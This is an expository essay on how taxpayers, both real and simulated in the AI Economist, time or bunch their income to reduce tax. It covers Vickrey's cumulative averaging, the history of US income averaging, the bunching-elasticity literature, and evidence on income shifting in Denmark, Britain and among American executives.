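### Changing the rates

The simplest remedy is to ban marginal rates that fall as income rises, which a programmer could do by sorting the planner's seven chosen rates from lowest to highest. If the rates also stayed the same between tax periods, no worker could owe less than it would by spreading the same income evenly across them.

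The drawback of a rising schedule is that the planner could no longer combine a high rate on middle incomes with a low rate on the most skilled worker's last few houses. We can't judge how large this drawback would be from the US Federal planner's results, because nobody chose its rates to suit this economy. A fairer test would be to train a planner that can choose any rising schedule.

One such schedule is the lower convex envelope of the invented tax, which charges 27.7% from 40 to 510 coins. A worker with perfect timing already pays this much on average, so the planner would lose no revenue from that worker by adopting this schedule. But the planner would lose revenue from workers with steady middle incomes, who would no longer pay 50%.

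A flat tax also removes the gain from moving income between profitable years. A 26% flat tax would collect about as much from the skilled worker as the gamed schedule did, but more from the poorest workers.

A third option is to keep the invented schedule but apply it to each worker's average income. The table shows the average yearly tax, in coins, that three workers would pay under each remedy, assuming that nobody changes how much they earn. The skilled worker averages 181 coins a year and times its income perfectly whenever that saves tax. The other two earn steady incomes of 100 and 30.

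| Tax | Skilled worker | Middle worker | Poor worker | Total | Skilled worker's rate on extra income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented schedule, each year separately | 47.0 | 38.0 | 6.0 | 91.0 | 27.7% |
| Envelope of that schedule | 47.0 | 24.6 | 6.0 | 77.6 | 27.7% |
| Flat 26% | 47.1 | 26.0 | 7.8 | 80.9 | 26% |
| Invented schedule on average income | 72.2 | 38.0 | 6.0 | 116.2 | 20% |

Averaging collects the most tax and taxes the skilled worker's next coin at the lowest rate. The worker can no longer avoid the 50% band by having a few very good years, so it pays the full tax the planner intended. The middle worker still faces a 50% rate on extra income, about twice the rate it would face under the envelope or the flat tax.

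Neither a flat tax nor a ban on falling rates stops workers from moving income into years when rates are low. The planner could prevent this by keeping its rates fixed for the whole episode, but that might lower welfare. In 2020 simulations, the fixed Camelback schedule was only competitive with the Saez planner, while the planner that could change its rates beat the Saez planner by 16%.

### Vickrey's cumulative tax

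In *Averaging of Income for Income-Tax Purposes* (1939), the economist William Vickrey proposed a way to tax average income without waiting until the end of a person's life. The government would recalculate the tax on everything the person has earned so far, then subtract what they have already paid.

In the simulation, where money earns no interest, the tax due in year *t* would be

*s*ₜ = *t* × *T*(*z̄*ₜ) − (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₜ₋₁),

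where *z̄*ₜ is the worker's average income from the first year to year *t*. After ten years, the payments add up to 10 × *T*(*z̄*₁₀). This is the smoothed benchmark, so the measured saving from uneven income is always zero.

Vickrey's full version includes interest, because someone who pays tax later can invest the money in the meantime. Let *V*ₜ be the value of all tax paid by year *t*, with interest at rate *i*. The taxpayer's adjusted total income is

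*A*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ + *i* × *V*ₜ₋₁.

The tax office finds the steady income that would have produced the same adjusted total and calculates what the yearly taxes on it would be worth now, with interest. The taxpayer owes that amount minus (1 + *i*) × *V*ₜ₋₁.

Vickrey's example is a taxpayer with a taxable income of $9,200 in 1937 and $18,500 in 1938, under the US surtax rates of the time and 5% interest. The surtax for 1937 is $252, which grows to $264.60 with a year's interest. The adjusted total, which includes the $12.60 of interest, is $27,712.60, and the tax on it is $1,204.02. Subtracting the $264.60 leaves $939.42 owed for 1938, compared with $1,065 if 1938 were taxed separately.

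The next table applies the interest-free version to two earlier examples. The first is the builder under the invented schedule, which stored materials to build 1 house in one year and 23 in the other. The second is the worker under the US Federal rates, with incomes of 50 and 250.

| Incomes in order | Total tax, each year separately | Vickrey's tax, first year | Vickrey's tax, second year | Vickrey's total |
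|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2, then 510.6 | 142.80 | 4.44 | 174.12 | 178.56 |
| 510.6, then 22.2 | 142.80 | 138.36 | 40.20 | 178.56 |
| 50, then 250 | 69.55 | 6.86 | 53.49 | 60.35 |
| 250, then 50 | 69.55 | 62.69 | −2.34 | 60.35 |

The builder loses its entire tax saving of 35.76 coins, and the worker under the US Federal rates no longer pays a penalty for uneven income. The order of the years affects only when they pay tax.

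Vickrey's method can also handle changing rates if the tax office applies each year's schedule to the same average income. In the earlier example of a flat tax that rises from 20% to 40%, a worker cut its bill from 90 coins to 70 by earning most of its income in the first year. Under Vickrey's method, it owes 20% of its average income of 150 coins for the first year and 40% of the same average for the second, or 90 coins in total, whichever year it earned the money in.

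The second row of the table shows a drawback. The builder owes 40.20 coins in a year when it earned only 22.2. Vickrey showed that if tax rates rise with income and don't change from year to year, someone having a below-average year never owes more that year than they would under ordinary yearly taxation. This isn't guaranteed when rates fall as income rises. The simulated builder can pay from its savings because it has no living costs, but a person might already have spent the money.

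Wisconsin had already run into a problem like this. From 1928 to 1932 it taxed people on their average income over three years, so when the Depression came, they owed tax based on better years. The state then abandoned the system. Vickrey's method is easier on taxpayers under rising rates because a bad year also lowers the average for the earlier years, and the taxpayer gets credit for the tax already paid on them.

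Vickrey wanted the averaging period to run from adulthood to death, because with shorter periods people could still gain by moving income from one period to the next. This would require long-lasting records, a separate tax table for each number of years, and rules for marriage and for people who move abroad. The simulation has none of these complications and would only need to store each worker's total income and tax paid.

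### Why the United States tried averaging and gave it up

The United States adopted a more limited form of averaging in 1964, at President Kennedy's request. According to Schmalbeck's *Income Averaging After Twenty Years* (1984), the aim was almost entirely fairness to people with fluctuating incomes. Without averaging, under the 1984 rates, a couple with $40,000 of taxable income one year and none the next would have paid almost 60% more tax than a couple with $20,000 each year.

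By the early 1980s, the calculation used the current year's income *y* and a base *B*, equal to 30% of the total income of the previous four years. If *y* was greater than *B*, the taxpayer could choose to pay

*T*(*B*) + 5 × [*T*(*B* + (*y* − *B*)/5) − *T*(*B*)].

Income averaging taxed the extra income as if it had arrived in five equal parts. In Schmalbeck's example, the tax is 10% on the first $10,000 and 20% above that. Someone earns $3,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $7,000 in the first four years and $30,000 in the fifth. Averaging cuts the tax for the fifth year from $5,000 to $3,400, which removes $1,600 of the $2,000 penalty for uneven income.

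This kind of averaging would not have stopped the simulated workers from gaming the tax, because it was optional and a worker that paid less on an uneven income could decline it. It also gave no immediate relief when income fell. Vickrey's method would have to be compulsory to prevent gaming, although he suggested making it optional if the courts objected to parts of it.

Congress repealed income averaging in the Tax Reform Act of 1986, probably because of its cost and the flatter rate structure. Averaging saved filers roughly $3.9 billion on about 6.6 million tax returns for 1981, and Congress had already cut it back in 1984 to reduce the deficit. Schmalbeck thought the fairness argument was too weak to justify the lost revenue, and that repeal was probably the best solution. The U.S. Treasury (1984) had proposed a smaller change, restricting averaging for full-time students.

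The 1986 Act also made averaging less necessary. The old law had 15 tax brackets with rates from 11% to 50% (Congressional Research Service, 1986). The Act replaced them with two rates, 15% and 28% (Lehman and Phelps, *Tax Reform Act of 1986*). For someone with taxable income in both years, moving a dollar from a bad year to a good one could add up to 39 cents in tax under the old rates, but only 13 cents under the new ones.

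Some of the unfairness remained. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Income Tax Reform* describes a writer who receives several years' income as a single advance and pays more tax than someone who earns the same amount in regular wages. According to the Tokyo Foundation, Canada also tried averaging, from 1972 to 1988.

### Taxes with a memory in simulation

Nobody appears to have trained simulated workers under an income tax that averages their earnings over several years. Past earnings can influence the rates the trained planner sets, but two workers with the same income this year owe the same tax, even if one earned much more last year.

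Two of the later simulations make payments depend on the past, TaxAI through its wealth tax and Dizaji's through its rule for sharing out revenue, but neither removes the gain from timing income.

New Dynamic Public Finance is an economic theory of taxes that depend on income history, but Zheng and colleagues note that its concrete results cover only economies with two steps. More recently, *On Vickrey's Income Averaging* (Steinerberger and Tsyvinski, 2020) uses a few basic conditions to derive how much weight an average should give to each past year. Over a long history, these weights decline exponentially. A planner could update such an average each year from one stored number per worker, but averaging wouldn't remove the gain from timing unless the program also corrected for tax already paid, as Vickrey's method does.

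Adding Vickrey's method to the AI Economist would be a good way to measure how much gaming lowers welfare. The workers would need to observe their total income and tax paid so far, and a new planner would have to learn alongside them. If this planner achieved much higher welfare than the original, uneven income, whether deliberate or accidental, had been lowering welfare substantially. If welfare barely changed, the original planner probably had little to gain from stopping the gaming.

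## Do real taxpayers bunch at tax thresholds?

Some real taxpayers bunch at tax thresholds, but they are mostly self-employed and do so at only a few thresholds. *Bunching* is an excess of taxpayers reporting incomes at or near a threshold. Economists look for it mainly at upward kinks, where the marginal tax rate jumps, because the amount of bunching there should depend on how strongly people respond to tax.

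### Why a higher rate collects people

Suppose the marginal rate rises from 15% to 28% at an income of $40,000. Someone who would have earned $41,000 at the lower rate now keeps 72 cents of each dollar above the threshold instead of 85, and may decide that the last $1,000 isn't worth the work. They have no reason to earn less than $40,000, because the old rate still applies below that income. Someone who would have earned $60,000 also cuts back, but still earns well over $40,000. People who would have earned slightly more than $40,000 therefore bunch at the threshold.

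A stronger response to tax makes this stretch wider, and Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used that to estimate the elasticity of taxable income. Suppose a person who would earn *n* without tax earns

*z* = *n* × (1 − *t*)^*e*

at a marginal rate of *t*, where *e* is the elasticity. The rate rises from *t*₁ to *t*₂ at the threshold *k*. The last person to stop there is the one who would choose exactly *k* at the higher rate, so *k* = *n* × (1 − *t*₂)^*e*. At the lower rate, the same person would have earned *n* × (1 − *t*₁)^*e*. If *w* is the width of the stretch, dividing the second income by the first gives

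(*k* + *w*) / *k* = ((1 − *t*₁) / (1 − *t*₂))^*e*.

If *h* people per dollar of income would have been in the stretch without the kink, the excess at the threshold is *B* = *h* × *w*. Solving for the elasticity gives

*e* = ln(1 + *B* / (*h* × *k*)) / ln((1 − *t*₁) / (1 − *t*₂)).

If there would normally be 1,000 taxpayers in every $1,000 of income around the $40,000 threshold, and an economist counts 1,695 extra people at the threshold, the stretch is $1,695 wide, or 4.24% of the threshold income. The top of the fraction is then ln(1.0424), about 0.0415, and the bottom is ln(0.85 / 0.72), about 0.166, so the elasticity is about 0.25.

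People can't hit a threshold exactly. A bonus or a dividend may arrive after they have decided how much to work, and many can only choose between a few jobs. So Saez expected a hump around the threshold, not a spike. In simulations of this jump in rates, an elasticity of 1 still produced a visible hump when people missed their target incomes with a standard deviation of $10,000. With errors of up to about $5,000, which Saez thought reasonable for many people at this income, the hump disappeared only if the elasticity was below 0.2 to 0.3.

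### American tax credits and the self-employed

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a US tax benefit for low earners that grows with earnings, then stays level, then shrinks. According to the online appendix to Mortenson and Whitten's *Bunching to Maximize Tax Credits*, a single parent of two in 2014 gained 40 cents of credit for each dollar earned up to $13,650. Above $17,830, the parent lost 21 cents of credit for each further dollar, until the credit ran out at $47,756. The first two thresholds are upward kinks. The last is a downward kink, and it was the largest kink this parent faced by Mortenson and Whitten's measure.

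The published version of *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching at the first EITC kink, but only among the self-employed. It also found bunching at the income where people began to owe income tax, but at no other kink. Mortenson and Whitten studied returns from 1996 to 2014 and found weak bunching at a few more kinks. For example, married people who filed separately bunched at one of the higher income tax thresholds in some years, but couples who filed jointly never did.

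Bunching at the first EITC kink can be very strong. Mortenson and Whitten estimate that in 2003, among single, self-employed parents of one child whose incomes were within $1,500 of the kink, 41% were there because of it. The estimate depends on the curve they use for how incomes would be distributed without the kink, and other curves give 34% to 51%.

Much of this bunching is probably evasion. Employers report wages to the tax authority, but self-employed people report their own income and can choose the figure that brings the largest refund. Saez showed that a simple model of evasion could explain the EITC results. Kuka (2014) compared two data sets in which people had different incentives to misreport income, and concluded that the bunching came mainly from noncompliance. The self-employed changed their actual work in response to the credit about as much as employees did. The simulated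 workers can't misreport their income, so wage earners are a better comparison in this respect.

### Danish employees and their employers

The best evidence on wage earners comes from Denmark. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2009) uses tax records for the whole population from 1994 to 2001, including 17.9 million yearly observations of wage earners. It focuses on the top tax threshold, which was 267,600 kroner (about $45,000) in 2000. Above that threshold, people kept about 30% less of each extra krone they earned.

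To estimate how many people would have been near the threshold without the tax, they fitted a smooth curve to incomes further away. The excess of wage earners near the threshold was 0.81 times the number expected in a band 1,000 kroner wide. By Saez's formula, the wage earner who moved furthest reduced their income by only about 810 kroner ($135) a year. The implied elasticity is about 0.01. For self-employed people, the excess was 18.4 times the expected number, and the elasticity was 0.23.

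The excess followed the threshold when the government moved it, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. But wage earners hardly bunched at all at a lower threshold, where the share of extra income they kept fell by only about 10%. Chetty and colleagues think this is because changing jobs takes effort. They calculate that even if a worker's underlying elasticity is 0.34, ignoring the top threshold costs the worker less than 2% of consumption, which is too little to make many people look for a different job. If these obstacles cost workers no more than 5% of consumption on average, their model implies an underlying elasticity of at least 0.34.

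Some people bunch without choosing to. Danish teachers bunched sharply at the top threshold because unions and employers had set salaries to suit the majority. Even teachers with large deductions bunched there, though they could earn at least 20,000 kroner more before they owed the top tax. The AI Economist's workers have no employer and don't have to search for jobs, so they should find it easier than Danish employees to stop at a threshold, although the payments they receive for houses and the materials they need still limit them.

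### When crossing the line raises the whole bill

Some tax systems have *notches*, thresholds where the tax bill itself jumps. In Pakistan, each bracket's rate applied to all of a person's income. For self-employed people, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so earning one more rupee added about 7,500 rupees to the tax bill. Anyone who earned slightly more than 300,000 would have had more money after tax if they had earned less.

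In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied about a million Pakistani tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. They found large, sharp bunching below the notches. But the ranges just above, where people could take home more by earning less, still contained about 90% of the wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed people expected without a notch. People with more experience of filing returns were less likely to be in these ranges.

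After correcting for this inertia, they estimated elasticities of about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and lower ones for wage earners. In the published version, *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Kleven and Waseem explain that a notch is such a strong incentive that even a modest elasticity can produce large bunching.

The Pakistani records also allow a test of whether people avoid downward kinks. In 2008 the government let wage earners choose between the old schedule and a new one without notches. This choice in effect replaced each notch with an upward kink and a downward kink. Kleven and Waseem found no significant bunching at the upward kinks and no gap in incomes around the downward ones. The convex-envelope argument predicted such a gap for a simulated worker that times its income well, though these wage earners were the group with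 the least control over their income.

### How people learn where the threshold is

People can only aim for a threshold if they know about it. In an interview study of 42 low-income families, 90% had heard of the EITC, but only two families knew that they had to earn a certain amount to get the most from it. *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods to Uncover the Impacts of the EITC on Earnings* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2012) cites that study and uses tax records of more than 75 million people to trace how the knowledge spread.

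In Chicago in 2008, 6.5% of EITC claimants were self-employed and reported exactly the income that brought the largest refund, compared with 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota. Nationally, such bunching nearly tripled between 1996 and 2009. It was more common where many people claimed the credit, where professional tax preparers were available, and where people more often searched Google for phrases containing the word "tax".

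The strongest evidence that people were learning comes from those who moved. People who moved to an area with more bunching began to report incomes that brought larger refunds, while people who moved to an area with less bunching continued to get larger refunds. If the local economy or local enforcement had caused the difference between areas, the second group's refunds should have fallen.

Although much of the self-employed bunching was misreporting, the knowledge also affected real work. Wage earners' refunds were 20% higher in the tenth of neighbourhoods with the most self-employed bunching than in the tenth with the least. That difference could reflect different local jobs, so Chetty and colleagues also compared parents before and after the birth of their first child, which makes a family eligible for a much larger credit. Wages followed similar paths in both kinds of neighbourhood before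 the birth, but afterwards they moved closer to the refund-maximising range in the high-bunching areas.

The simulated workers learned by trial and error. They received the current tax rates at every step and trained for the equivalent of about ten million tax years. A person sees perhaps fifty, and in most of them other changes in income hide the effect of a small tax saving. Most people would take far too long to learn this way, so it makes sense for them to copy a neighbour or pay a tax preparer.

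The workers share a network, so one worker's experience changes the policy they all use, much as knowledge spreads through a well-informed neighbourhood. But a worker doesn't need to be told a rule or be able to state one.

People can also keep a habit after the reason for it has gone. Under the Social Security Earnings Test, American pensioners who earn more than a set amount lose part of their current benefits. In *Earnings Adjustment Frictions*, Gelber, Jones and Sacks (2013) found that people continued to bunch at that amount even when the test no longer applied to them. A trained network that has stopped learning could do the same, which is one reason to test the workers under rates they have faced before.

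### Can bunching measure the elasticity?

Saez's formula needs *h*, the number of people who would have been in the stretch above the threshold if there were no kink. A single year's tax records don't show this number, because those people are now at the threshold. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that the elasticity therefore can't be recovered without further assumptions.

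In the earlier example, the economist counts 1,695 extra people at $40,000 but has to assume how crowded the hidden stretch would have been.

| Assumed taxpayers per $1,000 in the hidden stretch | Width of the stretch | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $3,390 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | $1,695 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | $848 | 0.13 |

A few people who respond strongly can produce the same excess as many people who respond weakly. Blomquist and colleagues prove more generally that, for any distribution of incomes with bunching at a kink and any positive elasticity, some distribution of preferences would produce exactly those incomes. Bunching shows that the elasticity is above zero, but not how large it is.

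Saez assumed that the hidden distribution follows a straight line between its two edges, and Chetty and colleagues used a more flexible curve in Denmark. The usual defence is that any smooth distribution looks straight over a short enough stretch, an argument that also appears in *Bunching*, Kleven's (2016) review of these methods. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this is circular because the length of the stretch depends on the elasticity, so an economist would have to know the elasticity already to know that the stretch is short.

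They then tested how much the assumption matters, using the income at which American married couples began to owe tax in the 1960s. Saez's preferred estimate for this threshold was 0.170. They assumed only that the hidden density lies between its values at the two edges, rather than that it follows a straight line. They also had to decide how wide a range of incomes around the threshold to leave out, because bunchers miss it by varying amounts.

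| Range left out around the threshold | Estimate by Saez's method | Possible elasticities |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 either side | 0.088 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
| $2,000 either side | 0.157 | 0 to 0.385 |
| $3,000 either side | 0.335 | 0 to 0.908 |
| $4,000 either side | 0.390 | 0 to 1.516 |

The range in the last row includes all values from zero to one, where most recent estimates by other methods fall, and some values from one to three, where most early ones fell. Even the narrower ranges depend on an assumption about people's preferences that can't be tested with the data.

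Other economists accept the criticism but think bunching is still informative. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021) offer several estimators with weaker assumptions. One limits how steeply the hidden distribution can rise or fall, which gives a range of elasticities. Others use taxpayers' characteristics to produce a single estimate. Economists can then compare the results to see how much they depend on the assumptions. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert found that the results changed little for some self-employed Americans.

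Another response is to get the missing distribution from a different source, such as an experiment or a similar group without the kink. In *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets*, Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) work out what can be inferred from bunching once that distribution is known, even if people respond to tax by different amounts. For self-employed Norwegians from 2006 to 2018, they put the average elasticity at no more than 0.161, leaving out any extra work people do because the tax has made them poorer. If being poorer has no effect on work, the limit falls to 0.073. These limits are tighter than those in all but the first row of the table, but Dutz and colleagues estimated the missing distribution by fitting a curve, much as Chetty and colleagues had. They report that their results don't depend much on how far they extend the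 curve.

Some questions may not require the elasticity. The economist Dylan Moore uses the number of people at a threshold to predict how much revenue a government would gain or lose by moving that threshold.

Another problem arises if people misunderstand the tax. In *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, Gelber, Jones and colleagues (2025) re-examined the Earnings Test using records of all US residents with a Social Security number born from 1939 to 1954. In 2019, the limit for pensioners under 66 was $17,640. Nearly all the bunching was just below the limit. Yet earning slightly more than the limit raises a person's later benefits, so many well-informed people should have chosen to earn just above it.

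Gelber and colleagues think some pensioners believed that crossing the limit would reduce their benefits on everything they had earned, as if the kink were a notch. A notch is a much stronger incentive, so people who think they face one will bunch heavily even if their elasticity is low. Applying Saez's formula to them will overestimate their elasticity.

### Looking for bunching in the simulation

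Bunching is a pattern across many people in one year, whereas tax gaming is a pattern in one worker's income over several years. A Danish consultant who earned exactly the top threshold every year would bunch without gaming the tax, because their income would be steady. A simulated worker that alternated between no income and 500 coins under tax rates that fall as income rises would be gaming the tax, but it couldn't bunch at an upward kink because the schedule has none. The two can overlap, since people may reach a threshold by moving income between years. Le Maire and Schjerning found that this shifting explains much of the bunching among self-employed Danes.

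The bracket counts that Zheng and colleagues report can't show bunching, but the workers' yearly incomes would be enough for a first look. The US Federal planner is the best place to start because its tax schedule never changes and its marginal rate rises at every cutoff. A researcher could count each worker's incomes separately, in one-coin bands on both sides of each cutoff, and look for a hump.

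To measure the hump, the researcher could train a second group of workers under the same schedule with one jump removed, for example by extending the 12% rate from 39.475 coins to 84.2. Their incomes would show the distribution without the kink at 39.475. Economists who work with tax records rarely have this information, and Blomquist and colleagues object mainly on that ground. The comparison would be imperfect because a change in one worker's behaviour also affects the prices and materials available to the others. It would also need several training runs under each schedule, since workers from the same run share a network and its learned behaviour.

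Saez's formula would be harder to apply than the count because it assumes a smooth range of earning abilities, and an economy of four workers has only four levels of skill. All other variation comes from luck and the workers' own choices.

Being paid by the house also makes it hard for a builder to stop exactly at a cutoff. A builder that gets 22.2 coins per house and earns nothing from trade makes 155.4 coins from seven houses and 177.6 from eight, so it can't stop at the 160.725 cutoff. The higher rate above the cutoff adds only 1.35 coins to the tax on the eighth house, so the builder will skip that house because of the kink only if it was barely worth building at the lower rate.

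If the builder skips it, the excess appears at 155.4 coins, about five below the cutoff. But a spike would appear at 155.4 under any tax, because every income this builder can have is a multiple of 22.2. Kleven and Waseem faced the same problem in Pakistan, where almost 60% of self-employed people reported their income in whole thousands and the notches were also at round numbers. They measured how much people favoured similar round numbers that had no notch, and subtracted that from the bunching. The researcher could compare the builder's spike at 155.4 with the spike at the same income in the runs without the kink.

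Economists have also built lumpy choices into the theory. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Lockwood and colleagues, 2022), each taxpayer can choose only from a small random set of incomes, which spreads the bunching out around a kink. Anagol and colleagues used the model to estimate both the coarseness of the choices and the elasticity, and found elasticities between 0.2 and 0.3 for South African small businesses at higher incomes. A builder's possible incomes are regularly spaced, not random, so the model would need some changes to apply to builders.

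Workers who sell materials would be easier to study. Each unit of wood or stone sells for a whole number of coins, at most 10, so sellers can get much closer to a cutoff. If the elasticity of 0.87 that Zheng and colleagues estimated for the whole economy applied to each worker, the rise in the tax rate from 12% to 22% at 39.475 coins would pull incomes up to about 4.4 coins above the cutoff down to it. This bunching should be visible in one-coin income bands if enough sellers earn about 40 coins a year.

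It would also be useful to know whether incomes gather just above or just below the cutoff. The workers receive their current marginal rate but not their distance from the next cutoff, so a worker that keeps earning until its rate rises will finish slightly above. To finish regularly just below, where the American pensioners stopped, a worker must have learned to anticipate the change.

None of this would be evidence of tax gaming under the US Federal rates, because uneven income never saves tax under them. To find such evidence, the researcher would have to repeat the count under the trained planner and follow each worker from year to year. A worker that finishes near 39 coins every year is only limiting how much it earns, but one that finishes near 39 in some years and far above 160 in others, with almost nothing in between, is much more likely to be timing its income.

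## Do real taxpayers move income between years?

Real taxpayers move income between years, but usually not as the simulated workers did. Income tax rates mostly rise with income, so people can save tax by evening out a volatile income. They can also save by delaying income until a tax cut. Alternating between high and low incomes saves tax only where marginal rates fall as income rises, and real examples of that are rare.

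Economists have studied the timing of income for decades. Yet Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the literature had mainly focused on tax evasion and not on tax gaming, citing the study of the simulated firm that learned to hide its profits and an experiment on tax compliance. Their description is fair for research on simulated taxpayers, but they overlooked a large literature on income shifting by real taxpayers, including a study of executives' pay that they had themselves cited in 2020.

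### Three reasons to move income

When marginal rates rise with income, someone with a good year and a bad year can save tax by moving income from the good year to the bad one, which is called *smoothing*. People can also save by delaying income until an announced tax cut takes effect, or by bringing it forward before a tax rise. If marginal rates fall as income rises, they can save by *alternating* between high and low incomes.

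| Reason | What the tax rates do | Effect on taxable income |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Rise with income | More even from year to year |
| Waiting for a lower rate | Change between years | Higher in the low-rate year |
| Alternating | Fall as income rises, over at least part of the range | Less even from year to year |

The simulated workers had reason to alternate between high and low incomes under the Saez and trained planners, and they could also gain by waiting when the trained planner changed its rates.

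### Smoothing a volatile income

Suppose the marginal tax rate jumps at 400,000 kroner, and a self-employed consultant makes 500,000 kroner one year and 300,000 the next. If the consultant leaves 100,000 in the business in the good year and takes it out in the bad one, taxable income is 400,000 in both. The consultant avoids the higher rate without working less.

Self-employed Danes can legally move income between years, as le Maire and Schjerning (2013) describe in *Tax bunching, income shifting and self-employment*. This is a problem for economists who estimate the elasticity of taxable income from bunching, the clustering of taxpayers at a tax threshold, because the usual formula treats everyone at the threshold as having chosen to earn less. With that formula, le Maire and Schjerning would have estimated an elasticity between 0.43 and 0.53. When they extended it to allow for shifting,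 they found that shifting explained more than half of the bunching, and their estimate fell to between 0.14 and 0.20.

British company owners respond to tax in a similar way. In *Intertemporal Income Shifting and the Taxation of Business Owner-Managers*, Miller, Pope and Smith (2024) matched company directors' personal tax records to the records of the companies they owned, so they could see both how much income each business generated and how much its owner took out. The owners' personal incomes bunched sharply at the threshold where the marginal rate rises by 20 percentage points. The total income of their businesses didn't bunch, even when averaged over several years, though it should have if the owners had been working less to stay below the threshold.

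Tax rises on incomes above £100,000 had a similar effect. Owners reported much less personal income, but their businesses generated as much income as before, even five years later.

Miller and colleagues then separated two motives by following owners over time. Someone smoothing a volatile income should be at the threshold in some years but not others, and should take out in bad years what they kept back in good ones. Owners who bunched in only some years followed this pattern, and on average they accumulated no profit in the company. Smoothing accounted for about half the bunching. It helps these owners because their incomes are so unstable. In companies with one director and one shareholder, about 40% of the variation in income was temporary, compared with roughly 10% for American workers.

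The other half came from owners who bunched consistently and built up profits inside the company. When they closed the company, they could pay capital gains tax on those profits, at a rate of only 10% in the period studied. Among owners whose businesses generated £150,000 a year, half kept more than £50,000 a year in the company and a quarter kept more than £90,000. The companies held the money as cash or similar assets and did not invest more.

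Owners who keep profits in their company for years act more like the simulated workers than owners who smooth their income do, because they put off income to reach a lower rate. But the lower rate comes from a different tax, so they don't need to alternate between years of high and low income. Almost no owners kept back enough to minimise their tax. Miller and colleagues think this is because people need money to live on and can't borrow freely against profits held in a company. Owners closer to retirement kept back more.

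### Waiting for a lower rate in Denmark

In May 2009, the Danish parliament cut the top marginal tax rate on earnings from 63% to 56%, starting in January 2010. Employers could legally pay wages up to six months after employees earned them, so an employee could ask to receive December's pay in January. A high earner who did this kept about 18% more of the delayed pay after tax.

Danish employers report pay to the tax agency every month. In *Tax Reforms and Intertemporal Shifting of Wage Income*, Kreiner, Leth-Petersen and Skov used these records to look for a dip in pay just before the tax cut and a jump just after it. They studied 219,179 private-sector employees who had earned more than 35,000 kroner (about $5,800) a month in 2008. They compared them with people who had earned 30,000 to 35,000 kroner and had little to gain from delaying their pay.

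Relative to the comparison group, the high earners' pay was 3% below its expected level in November, 5% below in December and 9% above in January. No other pair of months showed this pattern. The swing was larger at higher incomes, and the top 1% of earners moved close to 30% of an average month's pay.

These three months are enough to produce almost the entire elasticity that an economist would estimate from yearly incomes. Low pay in November and December reduces 2009 income by about 0.67%, and high pay in January raises 2010 income by 0.75%, so the tax cut seems to raise income by 1.42%. The share of extra income that people kept rose by 18% for the high earners and 2% for the comparison group, a difference of 16 points. Dividing 1.42 by 16 gives an elasticity of about 0.09, close to the 0.10 that Kreiner and colleagues estimated from the full records.

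| Pay records used, 2009 and 2010 | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| All 24 months | 0.10 |
| All months, leaving out people who appeared to shift income | 0.05 |
| December 2009 and January 2010 only | About 0.9 |
| All months except those two | 0.03 |
| All months except those two and November 2009 | 0.01 |

Kreiner and colleagues point out that people may need more than two years to change jobs or hours, so taxes may affect how much they work even if the elasticity over two years is near zero.

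### Why so few Danes waited

Fewer than 5% of the employees who could gain from shifting their pay did so, with a main estimate of 2.7%. This is the share whose pay was below normal in December and above normal in January, by at least half a normal month's pay each time, minus the share of the comparison group who fit the same pattern by chance. About half of the employees who shifted their pay seem to have delayed their November pay as well.

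Income shifting varied widely by employer. Kreiner and colleagues found no sign of it in the public sector. In private firms with fewer than 25 employees, 5% to 6% of high earners shifted income, compared with about 1% in firms with 500 or more. But among the five best-paid people in each firm, about 6% shifted income, whatever the firm's size. Senior managers in a large company can presumably arrange a late payment more easily than other staff.

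Savings and investments mattered less. Among people who held less than one month's disposable income in them, 2.3% shifted income, compared with 3.0% of those who held more than two months' worth.

Many people didn't know they could save tax by delaying income, although newspapers had written about it and a tax official had publicly confirmed that it was legal. In a telephone survey in January 2011, only 17% of the high earners knew both that waiting would save tax and that the law allowed it. Even in this informed group, only about 5.5% shifted income.

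Kreiner and colleagues say that delaying wages like this would be illegal in the United States and so count as tax evasion. They add that the authorities would struggle to prove that an employer had moved a bonus from December to January for tax reasons.

### Executives and their stock options

American executives with stock options can control when they receive taxable income by choosing when to exercise the options. In *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?* (2000), Austan Goolsbee studied several thousand executives using pay data from 1991 to 1995. When the top federal tax rates rose in 1993, the executives' taxable income fell sharply. The short-run elasticity of taxable income with respect to the share kept after tax was above 1, but after a year it was at most 0.4 and probably close to zero.

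Most of the fall came from a change in timing. Executives had exercised unusually many options in 1992, before the higher rates began, which left fewer for 1993. Executives without options responded only about a sixth as much to the tax rise.

In *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, Hall and Liebman (2000) reproduced Goolsbee's result for 1993 with their own data. But they found no similar shift around the two US tax reforms of the 1980s, and they found evidence that the rising stock market caused much of the surge in 1992. In *Taxes, High-Income Executives, and the Perils of Revenue Estimation* (2000), Goolsbee accounted for the stock market and still found that executives with options were more sensitive to the timing of tax changes.

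This dispute resembles the problem with the simulated workers, whose incomes could have been uneven by luck. A good year for share prices can look like tax planning if it happens to come just before a tax rise. The Danish study is more convincing on this point because its comparison group faced the same economy and monthly records show the dip and the jump on either side of New Year.

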